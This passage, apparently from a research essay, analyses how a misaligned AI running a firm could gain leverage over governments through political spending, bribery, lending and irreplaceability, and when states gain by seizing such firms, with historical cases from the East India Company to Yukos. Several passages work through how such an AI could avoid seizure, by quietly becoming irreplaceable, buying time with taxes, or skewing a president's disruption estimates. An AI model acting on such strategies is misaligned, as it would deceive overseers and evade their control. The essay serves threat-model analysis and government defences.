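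An article on the website of Rep. Ted Lieu's office counted 28 candidates with Leading the Future's support, of whom 25 had won their primaries and only one had lost. But a network that backs likely winners will have a good record whether or not its money helps. The Los Angeles Times' *'I got crushed'* (2026) describes a Montana candidate who had $877,000 of AI-funded advertising behind him and won by 30 points. He might have won comfortably without it. Sledge (2026) found in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that only 5 percent of the networks' direct spending had gone to contested races in the general election.

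The largest investment in such a race was the $4.8 million that committees linked to Leading the Future spent supporting Darline Graham, a Republican candidate for the Senate in South Carolina. She lost to an opponent who called her "Data Center Darline". On the same night, voters rejected AI data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures.

Money seems to work better on questions that most voters ignore. A cryptocurrency super PAC spent about $200 million on the 2024 elections, and a major bill on the industry followed. Donors from the AI industry copied the method. *Tech titans pour $50 million into super PAC to elect AI-friendly candidates* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) describes a plan for advertisements about immigration and economic opportunity that need not mention AI. But many voters already had strong opinions about data centres and jobs. A misaligned AI might want something more obscure, such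 as an exemption from reporting a company's owners, and few people would change their vote over that.

Election results also don't show how the winners will vote in Congress. Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* quotes Saurav Ghosh, a campaign finance lawyer, who expects the spending to bring results once the new Congress begins. A legislator who watched a super PAC spend millions against a colleague may quietly drop a bill.

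A rich AI could spend much more than this. Independent groups of all kinds had spent $3.1 billion on congressional races by 24 October, according to UA.News' *Independent groups spent $3.1 billion on US congressional elections*. A $100 billion fund earning 50 percent a year could match that with about 6 percent of one year's profit. But spending on that scale would be hard to hide, and it would give every candidate the AI opposed a strong campaign issue.

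### Hiring, bribing and lending

A company can also hire former officials, who know how an agency makes decisions and whom to call. Current officials may treat a possible future employer gently, even if no one has offered them a deal. Hiring experts can matter even more, because if nearly everyone who understands a system works for the firm that runs it, the government has to ask that firm whether the system is safe.

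Former officials lose their authority when they leave, though, and an election can remove everyone they knew. Former US senators are barred from lobbying Congress for two years after leaving office. A company also can't hire every expert. For example, Amba Kak, quoted in PYMNTS's *AI Companies Ramp Up Lobbying Efforts Amid Pressure in DC* (2026), advised the Federal Trade Commission on AI and now helps run the AI Now Institute, which often criticizes the industry.

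Bribery can buy a particular decision, which lobbying can't guarantee. But no court will enforce a bribe, so an official can take the money and do nothing, or demand more. Each new bribe creates another potential witness. If each official has a 5 percent chance of reporting the offer, an AI that bribes ten of them has a 60 percent chance that none of them reports it (0.95^10). With fifty officials, the chance is about 8 percent. A proven bribe also gives prosecutors a legal reason to seize the company's money. Bribery is therefore more useful to an AI that needs a single permit than to an AI that needs the loyalty of a whole government.

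Lending to a government gives the lender less power than the size of the debt suggests. If a city owes Quillback $200 million, the city already has the money and might be glad if Quillback disappeared. Quillback has power over the city only if the city needs another loan and nobody else will provide it. A national government is even harder to pressure, because a creditor can't send officers to seize its barracks, and a government that borrows in its own currency can create more of it. Doing so causes inflation, so governments prefer to keep lenders willing to lend, but because they have that option, a lender can rarely threaten a state with ruin for disobeying it.

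### Moving investment, and the structural power of business

Companies can move to places where governments treat them well. In *An Existing, Ecologically-Successful Genus of Collectively Intelligent Artificial Creatures*, Kuipers (2012) observes that the largest corporations "negotiate as peers with sovereign states" and keep their headquarters where the laws suit them.

The economist Raymond Vernon noticed in the 1970s that this power fades once a company has built something, a pattern he called the obsolescing bargain. Several countries may compete for a mine before it is dug, but afterwards the company can't move it and the host government can raise the company's taxes. The same applies to an AI's data centres, except that the AI can copy its software to another country and leave the building behind. It would still lose customers if the first country then banned its products.

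Even a company that never threatens to leave has some influence. In *Politics and Markets* (1977), the political scientist Charles Lindblom pointed out that in a market economy private firms decide most of what gets built and who gets a job. A government can forbid a firm to do something but can't simply order it to invest. Voters blame governments for unemployment, so officials have to offer businesses conditions they like. Lindblom later compared the market to a prison, because if a reform reduces profits, firms invest less, people lose their jobs and officials back down, even if no firm meant to punish anybody.

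In "The Ruling Class Does Not Rule" (1977), the sociologist Fred Block asked why governments protect the interests of business owners, who are often divided and pay little attention to politics. He argued that the people who run the state, whom he called state managers, need a healthy economy for tax revenue and public support, so they watch business confidence and avoid policies that would damage it. In his account, this restraint weakens in a major war, when the government directs much of production itself, and in a deep depression, when businesses have already stopped investing and losing their confidence does less harm. State managers can then pass reforms that businesses hate.

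Structural power of this kind would suit a misaligned AI because it involves no crime and no accomplices. But it mostly protects business in general. If Quillback alone cut its investment, competitors could invest in its place. A government that wanted Quillback to invest would try to make investment more profitable, but it wouldn't necessarily let the AI run as many copies of itself as it liked.

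An AI would have much more power if nobody could replace it. Carvalho suggests that AI companies could one day launch "the equivalent of national strikes" by denying a country access to critical applications. The government would still have its army, but soldiers couldn't do the work of the missing software.

### When it pays a state to seize a firm

The state's decision comes down to a comparison. Let *V* be the firm's value, *σ* the fraction of that value that survives a seizure, *T* the value of removing the threat, and *D* the cost of the disruption, including the fear that a seizure causes among other owners. The state gains by seizing the firm if

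*σV* + *T* > *D*

Suppose the firm is worth $2 trillion but would keep only a fifth of that value after seizure, because customers would leave and the software would work badly without its AI. The state would get property worth $400 billion. If the disruption cost $600 billion, the state would gain from seizure only if removing the threat was worth more than $200 billion.

The next table compares this case with two others. All the figures are illustrations.

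| Firm | *V* | *σ* | *D* | *T* must exceed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small, with competitors ready to serve its customers | $20 billion | 0.5 | $12 billion | $2 billion |
| Large and hard to replace | $2 trillion | 0.2 | $600 billion | $200 billion |
| Large, with an AI nobody can replace | $2 trillion | 0.05 | $1.5 trillion | $1.4 trillion |

An irreplaceable AI makes seizure less attractive. The state would get buildings and contracts that earn little without the AI, so *σ* falls, and hospitals, banks and ministries that rely on the AI would stop working, so *D* rises. The AI could strengthen this deterrent by threatening to strike, but a threat would convince officials that it was dangerous, which raises *T*. It might do better to say nothing and let officials foresee the disruption for themselves.

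Seizing a firm early costs the state less, but the evidence is usually weaker. Suppose a takeover would cost the country $100 trillion, so that *T* is $100 trillion multiplied by the probability that seizing this firm prevents a takeover. Seizure is then worth the cost if that probability is above 0.002 percent for the small firm, 0.2 percent for the large firm and 1.4 percent for the irreplaceable one. But a state that seized every large firm at the 0.2 percent threshold would be wrong about 499 times out of 500. Courts would rightly ask for better evidence, and owners would move their money abroad.

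Like the state managers Block describes, officials also face the political consequences of the disruption immediately, perhaps at the next election, while the takeover they prevent might have been ten years away. If they give *T* only a tenth of its real weight, they will not seize the large firm unless *T* exceeds $2 trillion.

The firm can also pay the state to leave it alone. If *T* is $300 billion in the middle case, the state gains $100 billion by seizing a firm that stands to lose $2 trillion. Both would do better if the firm paid $150 billion in extra taxes instead. This would be a sensible settlement with an ordinary company, but a misaligned AI could use the extra time to become irreplaceable.

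A state has options between seizing a firm and doing nothing. It can require hospitals to keep a second supplier, which lowers *D*, or find a buyer able to run the business, which raises *σ*. It can also become a part-owner. Kommersant mentions reports that the US government has discussed taking stakes in leading AI companies. Owning stakes would give officials a better view of what the companies do, but also a financial reason to protect them.

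### A state that needs its citizens less

Over time, dependence on AI could change what a government wants as well as what it can do. In 2025 Jan Kulveit and colleagues introduced the term "gradual disempowerment" for a slow loss of human influence. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) contrasts this with older stories of a sudden takeover.

Their argument begins with the fact that modern states need their citizens to work, pay taxes and serve as soldiers. This gives governments a reason to educate people, keep them healthy and listen to them. If AI systems do most of the work, wages fall as a share of the economy and the state depends increasingly on taxes from AI firms. Those firms can use their wealth to win favourable laws, which make them richer.

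Suppose a government collects $5 trillion a year, 80 percent of it from ordinary people's wages and spending. If half of them stopped work in protest and had nothing to spend, the government would lose $2 trillion. If ordinary people provided only 20 percent of revenue, the same protest would cost the government $500 billion, while a strike by the AI firms could cost it most of its revenue. Similarly, governments that rely on oil revenue have sometimes neglected their citizens, though Norway, which was a democracy before it found oil, has not.

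Carvalho goes further, writing that once robots can fight and AI systems can invent, a country's military and economic power no longer depends on its population. Its elite, which is human in his account, then has little reason to pay for public education.

The main objection in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* is that some humans will still own the capital by default, and governments could tax any income AIs earn at more than 50 percent. If their AI advisers are truthful, the few dozen people who run the leading states and AI companies will learn that they are losing control, and they are few enough to agree on a response. The essay therefore argues that gradual disempowerment would probably leave a small group of humans in charge unless the AIs are misaligned. Its guess is that all humans losing power despite solved alignment is about a tenth as likely as either extreme concentration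 of power or a catastrophe from misalignment.

This is a strong objection to the claim that competition alone could disempower everyone. It offers little reassurance about Quillback's AI, which is misaligned from the start and would not warn its owner truthfully. The essay accepts that wealth and formal office protect people much less in that case.

Voters are another obstacle, because the right to vote doesn't depend on paying taxes. Retired people do little paid work, yet politicians compete for their votes. UA.News' *AI groups spent $15 million on US congressional elections*, citing CNBC, reports a survey in which 52 percent of registered voters wanted companies to pause advanced AI until Congress passed rules for it. But voting only helps while elections are fair and voters can find out what AI firms are doing. It is also slow, since national elections are years apart and an AI could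 become much harder to replace in between.

Rich people and companies also oppose one another. In a Democratic primary in New York, Leading the Future spent over $8.1 million against Alex Bores, a co-author of the state's AI safety law, and Public First spent about $15 million to support him. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who also campaigned on AI safety. Fortune (2026) concluded in June that AI companies had received very little for their money across 35 elections. Elon Musk alone gave $446 million in the 2026 campaign, more than five times what all the AI super PACs spent. This rivalry makes it hard for one AI to buy a government. It protects less against AIs as a group, because Public First and Leading the Future both have donors who profit from AI, even though they disagree about regulation.

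Nationalism could also help, because many voters who accept a powerful company from their own country would object to rule by an AI on foreign servers. But it can also lead governments to adopt AI faster. A spokesman for Leading the Future defended its programme as a way to win the race against China, and a government that fears losing such a race will be reluctant to shut down its best AI company.

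The government could also use its own AI systems to trace a firm's hidden accounts and take over the firm's work after a seizure, which would raise *σ* and lower *D*. But these systems need to be different from the ones they check. A ministry that buys its AI auditor from Quillback's supplier could end up with two AIs that share blind spots, as Anthropic's shop did.

*Why do we need social singularity?* argues that gradual scenarios share the assumption that AI progress continues without interruption while people lose influence. Mass unemployment might instead cause a slump or a revolt that stops investment in AI. The slow pace also gives governments time to learn, though whether they use it depends partly on who tells them what is happening.

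### Command without information

Suppose a president's army obeys her every order. She learns about the economy from an AI, which also lists her options and reports the results of her decisions. She has to decide whether to seize the $2 trillion firm, and the AI wants the firm left alone.

If *T* is $300 billion, the benefits of seizure come to $700 billion and the disruption costs $600 billion, so she should go ahead. But the AI tells her that the disruption will cost $710 billion, which exaggerates the true figure by about 18 percent, well within the range over which honest economists might disagree. She decides against seizure, so the AI has prevented it without anyone disobeying her.

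She still has legal control of force. Chin and colleagues define control as reliably achieving attainable goals, and by that definition she lacks it, because she wants to stop dangerous firms and can't tell which they are. How much this matters in practice depends on whether she has another source of information. If her own inspectors or a newspaper can show her that the figures are false, she can dismiss the AI and send soldiers to its data centres. An AI can't run without computing power, as Arbel and colleagues note. In that case she has real control, even if the AI misled her for a while.

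If the AI can also distort or block all her other sources of information, she controls force in name only. This could amount to a takeover, but it would be fragile because the AI would have to keep deceiving her and everyone who might warn her. An engineer who showed a general the real accounts could end it. The AI's position would be more secure if the army also consisted of machines that followed its instructions, as in Christiano's story, but then the state would not really have kept its armed forces.

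Leaders have always depended on advisers, and *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues, probably correctly, that handing decisions to a well-aligned AI could improve those decisions. But a misaligned AI might give excellent advice about everything except the few decisions that threaten it, so years of good advice would not show a president whether her AI was aligned.

She could compare the AI's figures with those of an AI from another developer, and send people to find out on site what the hospitals would actually do if the software stopped. She could also run the ministries without the AI for a week. A government that couldn't get through that week would still command its army but couldn't safely order it to switch the AI off.

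## History: companies that gained power over governments

Companies have occasionally dominated governments that had armies. The English East India Company did so in Bengal, and many people believe United Fruit did so in Guatemala. The banks that governments rescued in 2008 obtained hundreds of billions in public money without using soldiers, though they never ruled anyone. An AI that runs companies would also start without soldiers, so it matters whose force each of these companies relied on.

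### The East India Company in Bengal

Queen Elizabeth I chartered the English East India Company on 31 December 1600, giving a group of London merchants the sole right to trade between England and Asia. Charles II later allowed the Company to keep soldiers and make war on non-Christian rulers. It held these powers under licence and had to keep asking for renewals.

The East India Company was fairly weak in India for its first 150 years. It went to war with the Mughal Empire in 1686 and lost. In Bengal, the empire's richest province, it bought cloth with silver and borrowed from local bankers. In 1717 the emperor exempted the Company's exports from customs duty. Robins (2012), in *The Corporation That Changed the World*, describes how its officials used the exemption for their private trade and sold exemption passes to Asian merchants, which cost Bengal revenue. The nawabs, who governed Bengal,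 made the Company pay extra duties seven times between 1727 and 1749. One of them, Alivardi Khan, also objected to its defences at Calcutta, asking why merchants needed a fortress.

His grandson, Siraj-ud-Daula, ordered the Company to demolish its fortifications and stop selling the passes. It refused, and in June 1756 his army captured Calcutta.

Robert Clive, a former clerk, sailed from Madras with Company troops and Royal Navy ships and retook Calcutta early in 1757. The Company then conspired with Mir Jafar, one of the nawab's leading soldiers, and with the richest bankers in northern India. At Plassey on 23 June, about 3,000 Company troops faced perhaps 50,000 of the nawab's, but the conspirators held back much of his army. The Company won and made Mir Jafar nawab. According to the Lowy Institute's review of his history of the Company, William Dalrymple presents Plassey as a "palace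 coup" for which Bengali bankers paid the Company more than £4 million.

The conspirators had expected to use the Company's soldiers for their own ends, but the soldiers stayed and the Company replaced nawabs as it liked. In 1763 one of these nawabs, Mir Kasim, tried to restore fair competition by abolishing internal customs duties for everybody, which made the Company's exemption worthless. The Company went to war with him over this, and in 1764 it defeated the combined forces of Mir Kasim, a neighbouring ruler and the Mughal emperor at Buxar.

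In August 1765 the emperor granted the Company the *diwani*, the right to collect the revenue of Bengal and two neighbouring provinces. Clive expected a profit of about £1.65 million a year. Local officials continued to collect the taxes, and the emperor remained the sovereign on paper, much as Dana remained the owner of Quillback.

The Company spent much of the revenue on soldiers. Its Bengal army grew from 2,900 Indian soldiers after Plassey to 50,000 within a few years, according to Business Standard. The article quotes a historian who said the conquest of India was "as much bought as fought". The Company could hire this many soldiers because many men were willing to serve any employer who paid regularly, and the declining Mughal Empire could not stop the hiring. An AI with the same amount of money would find it much harder to raise an army of that size in the United States.

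Company rule was a disaster for the people of Bengal. Drought in 1769 led to a famine that killed an estimated 1.2 million to 10 million people. The Company kept collecting taxes throughout, while some of its officials bought up rice and sold it at famine prices.

### Rescue in 1773, abolition in 1858

By 1770–71 the Company's military and commercial spending in Bengal was 50 percent higher than its revenue there. When a banking crisis spread across Europe in 1772, the Company owed more than £1.5 million on bills its officials had sent to London, £300,000 to the Bank of England and nearly £1 million in tax. It asked the government for help.

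Parliament lent the East India Company £1.4 million in 1773 and imposed conditions. The Company could pay shareholders no more than 6 percent a year until it had repaid the loan. A new governor-general and council would run its Indian territories, and Parliament would choose a majority of the five members. The government could read all letters that arrived from India, and the Company's officials could no longer accept presents.

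The Company had many allies in Parliament, since many members owned its shares and men who had grown rich in India bought seats. It also successfully claimed the *diwani* as its own property, although the state had spent heavily on the forces that protected it, according to Dalrymple in Open's *The First Predator*. This influence probably helped it get gentler terms. The prime minister, Lord North, thought the Crown would govern the Company's territory better but left the Company in charge, according to the UK Parliament website. Still, the Company could not refuse the loan, and its army was far away in India.

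Parliament gradually took away the East India Company's remaining powers. It increased the state's control in 1784, ended the Company's monopoly on trade with India in 1813 and stopped it trading in 1833. In 1857 much of the Company's Bengal army rebelled. British troops helped put down the rebellion, and in 1858 the Crown took over the government of India. The shareholders did well at the expense of Indian taxpayers. Parliament had guaranteed them a dividend of 10.5 percent until 1874, and then gave them £200 for every £100 of stock. A misaligned AI that controlled the Company and wanted power rather than dividends would have lost that power in 1858.

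Robins, whose background is in responsible investment rather than academic history, describes the conquest of Bengal as an extreme form of corporate takeover. This fits the motive for the conquest, since Clive was working for the Company and for himself, but it understates the role of the British state, which provided warships and some regular soldiers because it was fighting a world war against France.

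The Dutch East India Company had similar powers. In 1619 it seized the port of Jayakarta on Java, burned it and built its Asian headquarters, Batavia, on the site. La Gaceta's *¿Progreso o distopía?* reports a dispute over AI-run companies in which Milei hopes to make Buenos Aires a new Amsterdam, while Harari warns of a new Batavia. In Amsterdam the company answered to the government that had licensed it, but on Java it had more guns than the local ruler. Buenos Aires would resemble Amsterdam more than Batavia as long as Argentina's soldiers obeyed their government.

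### United Fruit and Guatemala

The United Fruit Company of Boston grew bananas in Central America and sold them in the United States and Europe. By the early 1950s it was Guatemala's largest landowner, with about 550,000 acres, most of which it did not farm. It also controlled the country's main railway and its only important Atlantic port.

In June 1952 President Jacobo Árbenz's government passed Decree 900, a land reform. The state could take unused land from estates larger than 90 hectares (224 acres), give it to peasants and pay the owners in government bonds. The payment was based on the value owners had declared for tax, which United Fruit had kept low. The government offered about $3 an acre for the first large piece of United Fruit's land, and the US State Department demanded about $75 on the company's behalf.

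United Fruit wanted the US government to remove Árbenz. It hired well-connected lobbyists and the publicist Edward Bernays, who took American journalists on tours of Guatemala and encouraged them to write about communism there. In 1952 President Truman authorised a covert plan to overthrow Árbenz, with help from the company and from neighbouring dictators. Officials dropped the plan when word of it leaked, but President Eisenhower approved a new one the next year.

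In June 1954 about 480 rebels, armed and trained by the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA), crossed into Guatemala. The Guatemalan army had 5,000 soldiers and won the early fighting. But its officers feared that the United States would invade if the rebels lost, and they refused to keep defending President Árbenz. He resigned on 27 June. The new government reversed the land reform, and United Fruit got its land back. Guatemala had a civil war from 1960 to 1996.

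The army outnumbered the rebels by about ten to one, so Árbenz was defeated mostly by the threat of a much larger army behind the rebels. In his story of the Omega Team, Tegmark left open how a company could find soldiers willing to desert their government. One answer, based on this case, is that they may desert if they expect a stronger state to attack. The United States had also used its influence in Guatemala in 1930, when it refused to recognise a general who had seized power, and he resigned within two weeks.

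A businessman could also hire an armed force if the government was weak enough. In 1911 Samuel Zemurray, a banana trader who later ran United Fruit, paid for a small band of mercenaries to help overthrow the government of Honduras. The politician he had backed soon became president and rewarded him with land and tax exemptions.

Historians disagree about how much United Fruit mattered in the 1954 coup in Guatemala. Stephen Schlesinger and Stephen Kinzer put the company near the centre of events in *Bitter Fruit* (1982). They stress its connections to American officials, including the secretary of state and the director of the CIA, brothers whose former law firm had worked for it. In *Shattered Hope* (1991), Piero Gleijeses argues that American officials acted mainly because they feared communism. Árbenz was close to Guatemala's communists, who had helped to design the land reform. After the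 coup, the CIA searched his government's papers for proof of Soviet control and found very little, which suggests that the fear was exaggerated, though it may still have been sincere.

Gleijeses probably has the better explanation of why the United States acted. Within a week of Árbenz's resignation, the US Justice Department sued United Fruit for monopolising the banana trade, and in 1958 the company agreed to give up part of its business to a new competitor. A government acting only for the company would be unlikely to have done this. Still, United Fruit had spent years encouraging Americans to see Árbenz as a communist threat, so the two explanations overlap. An AI-run firm could similarly present a foreign government's regulations as a threat to national security. If it persuaded a powerful government to act, it would have no more control over what that government did next than United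 Fruit had.

### The bank rescues of 2008

By 2008 many American and European banks had lost heavily on mortgages. Banks owe one another money, and businesses rely on banks to pay wages and suppliers, so the collapse of one large bank can bring down others and then ordinary firms. On 15 September the American investment bank Lehman Brothers went bankrupt after officials failed to find a buyer, and lending around the world began to freeze.

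In 2008 the US government asked Congress for $700 billion. The House of Representatives rejected the bill on 29 September, and US share prices fell by almost 9 percent that day. Four days later the House passed an amended version by 263 votes to 171. This was a fast and very large example of the structural power of business. Legislators could see the damage for themselves, so no bank had to threaten them.

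The US government eventually paid out $443.5 billion under the programme. Most of it came back, and the Congressional Budget Office put the final cost at $31.1 billion, largely for help with mortgages. In Britain, government loans to banks and investments in them peaked at £137 billion, and a 2021 official estimate put the cost at £33 billion.

Governments demanded a lot in return. The US Treasury bought special shares that paid 5 percent a year at first and 9 percent after five years. It also took rights to buy ordinary shares, and limited dividends and executives' pay. It gave the first $125 billion to nine large banks and pressed them all to accept, including some that said they didn't need it. The insurer American International Group (AIG) had to hand over a stake of almost 80 percent. Britain took 43 percent of Lloyds and most of Royal Bank of Scotland, whose chief executive had to leave.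 It told both banks to keep lending to homeowners and small businesses. Britain also nationalised Northern Rock under an emergency law, and the bank's shareholders received nothing.

These rescues mainly protected the banks' creditors. Many shareholders lost most of their investment, and some managers lost their jobs. In 2010 Congress passed stricter rules for banks, including a requirement that the largest ones plan how to close without a public rescue. Such a plan reduces *D*, the disruption from shutting a firm, in the calculation of when a state gains by seizing one.

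The state had less control over AIG than its ownership stake suggested. In March 2009 AIG paid about $165 million in bonuses to staff in the division whose trades had nearly destroyed it. Politicians were furious, but government lawyers concluded that the contracts were binding. AIG's chief executive, whom the government had brought in, said he needed people who understood the trades in order to close them safely. A state that rescued Quillback might likewise take all of Dana's shares but leave the AI in charge because nobody else could run the software, which would be a good result for a misaligned AI.

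Lehman's failure shows the danger of relying on this kind of protection. Officials may underestimate the disruption a failure would cause, or decide they have already rescued enough firms. They may not learn they were wrong until after the firm has failed.

### Whose force it was

| Company | Whose force | What it gained | Where its power stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| East India Company | Its own soldiers, with British ships and troops | Taxes, and later rule over most of India | It accepted Parliament's terms in 1773 and lost India in 1858 |
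| United Fruit | Rebels with CIA backing, and the threat of a US invasion | The return of its land | It could not stop the US government from suing it |
| Banks in 2008 | None | Public money and guarantees | They gave up shares and accepted stricter rules |

Of these firms, only the East India Company came to rule, and it did so with its own army and a state's permission. None of them defeated the government at home. The East India Company beat a nawab in Bengal and had 250,000 men by the early nineteenth century, but it still had to petition the prime minister in London. *A Licence to Print Money*, in the Dublin Review of Books, describes this force as larger than the armies of Europe's nation states.

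Like the banks, an AI that relied on money alone could expect a government to keep its firm running but not to follow its orders. To go further, it would need soldiers. Judging by the historical cases, it could find them in a country whose government is falling apart, or in a powerful state that already has its own quarrel with the AI's opponent. It might also persuade a government to let it run the army's machines, as in Christiano's story. That arrangement would be a modern version of the Company's charter.

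### How an AI-run firm would differ

An AI-run firm could move much faster than these companies did. The emperor granted the *diwani* in August 1765, but the news didn't reach London until April 1766. *Should AIs be people too?* (Brakel, 2026) observes that the Dutch company could act only as fast as its human officers, while an AI can make thousands of copies of itself. An AI-run firm could therefore expand before legislators had finished their first inquiry. But conquest also required recruits, weapons and taxes, which an AI can't copy.

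Copies of one AI might also work together better than the Company's staff did. The directors banned private trade inside Bengal, but Clive set up a syndicate with a monopoly on salt, betel nut and tobacco. The directors ordered the syndicate to stop in 1766, but it did not wind up until September 1768. In the famine year of 1770–71, the Company's officials sent home more than £1 million of their own money while the Company was heading for insolvency. The Irish Times' *Argentina’s AI chief executives are a scary thought* (2026) objects to Harari that corporations already behave as non-human intelligences, pursuing profit whatever the harm. That is partly true, but the East India Company pursued profit badly because its employees were pursuing their own. If the copies did share a single goal, a firm they ran might never need a loan like the one that gave Parliament a chance to intervene in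 the Company.

An AI would not fear prison, but that probably matters less than it seems, because the East India Company's leaders had little reason to fear it either. A parliamentary inquiry found in 1773 that Clive had acquired his fortune illegally, and the House of Commons responded by praising his services to the country. Warren Hastings, the first governor-general, stood trial before the House of Lords from 1788 and was acquitted in 1795.

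The Company's leaders were restrained more by their own ambition to retire to England with a country house and a seat in Parliament. Its shareholders lived in England too, so neither group had a reason to send the Company's army against London. A misaligned AI would have no such attachment to any country, but it would still need soldiers willing to fight for it, and most of them would have homes and families in some country.

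### Famous cases

People remember these companies because they were unusual. Other European companies traded in Bengal without coming to rule it. A Dutch fleet went there in 1759 and failed, and the French company went into liquidation ten years later. Dalrymple argues that an alliance of three Indian powers could have destroyed even the English company in 1780 if the three had stayed together. Nobody has counted all the companies that tried to dominate a government, so we can't infer from the successful ones how often such attempts work.

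The best-known cases also tend to be violent. Historians write about Plassey and the 1954 coup in Guatemala because people fought and died. A company that quietly obtained a tax exemption, or hired the only official who understood its business, would leave them much less to study. An AI that wanted to avoid attention would probably prefer such methods, for which the historical record is thinnest.

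## History: governments that seized wealth or broke companies

The nawab of Bengal and President Árbenz lost to companies that had soldiers on their side. Governments have done much better against rich opponents without armed protectors. In the past 25 years, they have jailed the owner of a huge oil company and halted what would have been the world's largest share sale. They have also seized billions of dollars in bitcoin, though thieves backed by another state have kept most of what they stole.

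### Yukos

Mikhail Khodorkovsky's bank acquired most of the Russian state oil company Yukos in the mid-1990s for about $300 million. By 2003 Yukos pumped about a fifth of Russia's oil, and he was the country's richest man. He gave money to opposition parties, and friendly members of parliament helped Yukos resist higher oil taxes. At a televised meeting in February 2003, he complained to President Vladimir Putin about official corruption.

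Police arrested Khodorkovsky's business partner, Platon Lebedev, in July 2003. Armed agents arrested Khodorkovsky himself on 25 October, when his plane stopped in Siberia to refuel. Within a week, prosecutors had frozen more than 40 percent of Yukos's shares.

The government's main legal instrument against Yukos was a tax bill. Yukos had sold its oil through trading companies in low-tax regions. The tax ministry treated those companies as shams and charged Yukos the tax it would have owed without them. The first bill was about $3.4 billion for 2000, and by the end of 2004 the bills for several years totaled more than $20 billion. Yukos struggled to pay because courts had barred it from selling its assets.

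On 19 December 2004 the state auctioned Yuganskneftegaz, the subsidiary that pumped about 60 percent of Yukos's oil. An unknown company, registered two weeks earlier, won with a bid of about $9.4 billion, and the state oil company Rosneft bought the winner within days. Yukos went bankrupt in 2006 and ceased to exist in November 2007. The state took about a year and a half after the first arrest to get the main oil fields, and over four years to eliminate the company.

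Yukos had published the names of its main shareholders in 2002 to attract investors, so officials already knew who they were. They also needed little help from abroad. Days before the auction, Yukos filed for bankruptcy in Texas, and a judge there temporarily barred both the expected buyer, the state gas company Gazprom, and its Western banks from taking part. The banks withdrew their loans, but the auction went ahead. Property outside Russia was harder to seize. Yukos's managers moved foreign subsidiaries into Dutch foundations, and the Dutch courts refused to recognise the Russian bankruptcy.

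Russian share prices fell by about 10 percent on the first trading day after Khodorkovsky's arrest. In 2014 the European Court of Human Rights ordered Russia to pay Yukos's shareholders about €1.9 billion, and arbitrators in The Hague awarded the former majority owners $50 billion. Russia lost its final appeal against the larger award in October 2025, but it has refused to pay and still has the oil fields.

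### Ant Group

China's government ended Jack Ma's control of Ant Group without taking any of his shares. Ma was the country's richest businessman and Ant's controlling shareholder. Ant ran Alipay, a payments app with about a billion users, and arranged loans through it. It planned to sell shares worth over $34 billion in Shanghai and Hong Kong on 5 November 2020, at a price that valued the company at more than $300 billion. On 24 October, Ma said in a speech that Chinese banks had a pawnshop mentality and that regulators were stifling innovation.

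On 2 November four regulators summoned Ma and two of Ant's executives. They also published draft rules for online lending. Ant had put up only about 2 percent of the money for the loans it arranged, and banks had supplied most of the rest. The draft would require Ant to provide at least 30 percent of the money for loans it made jointly with banks. The Shanghai stock exchange suspended the listing the next day, citing the changed regulatory conditions, and Ant suspended the Hong Kong sale.

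The suspension came ten days after the speech. The regulators had Ant's prospectus, which described its business and owners, and they needed only the cooperation of an exchange they supervised. Over almost three years, they and other authorities took further measures. The government made Ant reorganise as a financial company under the central bank's supervision. Ma gave up control in January 2023, when his share of the votes fell from over 50 percent to about 6 percent. Six months later, regulators fined Ant and its subsidiaries about $1 billion.

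When Ant offered to buy back shares that summer, it valued itself at about $79 billion, roughly a quarter of its planned valuation. Other owners bore much of the cost. A wider campaign against technology companies cut their market value by more than $1 trillion, and investors became much more cautious about China.

Alipay kept working throughout. The government had removed the man who controlled the company and left the staff and software in place.

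### The reserves of Russia's central bank

Russia invaded Ukraine on 24 February 2022. Four days later the European Union and the United States banned transactions with Russia's central bank, and other allies took similar steps. Together they blocked about $300 billion, nearly half of the bank's reserves. Western governments could not reach most of the rest, which was held in Chinese yuan or in gold stored in Russia.

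Russia's central bank held the money openly, so nobody had to trace it. But the EU needed Euroclear, a Belgian company that keeps securities for banks and governments, to cooperate. It also needed all 27 member states to renew the freeze every six months, and Hungary repeatedly threatened to refuse. In December 2025 the EU therefore changed the legal basis for the freeze, as Magyar Hírlap's *Brüsszel bekeményít* (2025) reports. It used Article 122 of one of its treaties, which covers serious economic difficulties and requires only a qualified majority, to freeze about €210 billion indefinitely despite opposition from Hungary and Slovakia.

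The EU has frozen these Russian assets but has not seized them. It intends to release them only after Russia ends the war, pays Ukraine for the damage and no longer poses a serious risk to Europe's economy. In October 2026 Euroclear still held €204 billion of them, according to The Kyiv Independent's *Russia's legal siege over assets continues* (2026). Sanctions and Russian countermeasures had cost Euroclear €260 million so far that year in lost income and direct costs, including provisions for claims in Russian courts. But the frozen assets had earned €3.6 billion, about 14 times as much. Most of these earnings go to the EU to support Ukraine, which had received €8 billion from them since July 2024.

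Russia has fought back through the courts. In May 2026 a Moscow court upheld the Russian central bank's claim against Euroclear for 18.17 trillion roubles (about $249 billion). The EU amended its rules in July so that European courts could bar claimants from enforcing Russian judgments elsewhere. Kommersant's *Echos* (2026), relaying a French newspaper, reports that the central bank then asked a Brussels court to send a bailiff to Euroclear for records of its contacts with EU institutions. In a separate case, Belgium's highest administrative court annulled the Belgian Treasury's refusal to release a Russian bank's assets, because the power to decide had been unlawfully delegated to the Treasury.

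EU officials consider spending the frozen Russian money itself the least desirable way to fund Ukraine. They fear legal claims and damage to Euroclear, which other governments and banks trust with their savings. The freeze also didn't end the war, since Russia could still sell oil and gas and pay its soldiers in roubles. An opponent that loses its foreign savings can still have plenty of power at home.

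### The Prince Group's bitcoin

On 14 October 2025 the US government revealed that it had about 127,271 bitcoin, then worth $15 billion. Baker McKenzie's *Department of Justice seizes about 15 billion in bitcoin* (2025) describes the court action to keep them as the largest forfeiture case in the department's history. Prosecutors say the coins are the proceeds of Chen Zhi's Prince Group, a Cambodian conglomerate that allegedly forced trafficked workers to defraud people online. Chen denies the charges.

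The United States used civil forfeiture, in which the government sues the property itself. Cambodia sent Chen to China in January 2026, but Davis+Gilbert's *Byteing Back* (2026) explains that the American case could continue without him.

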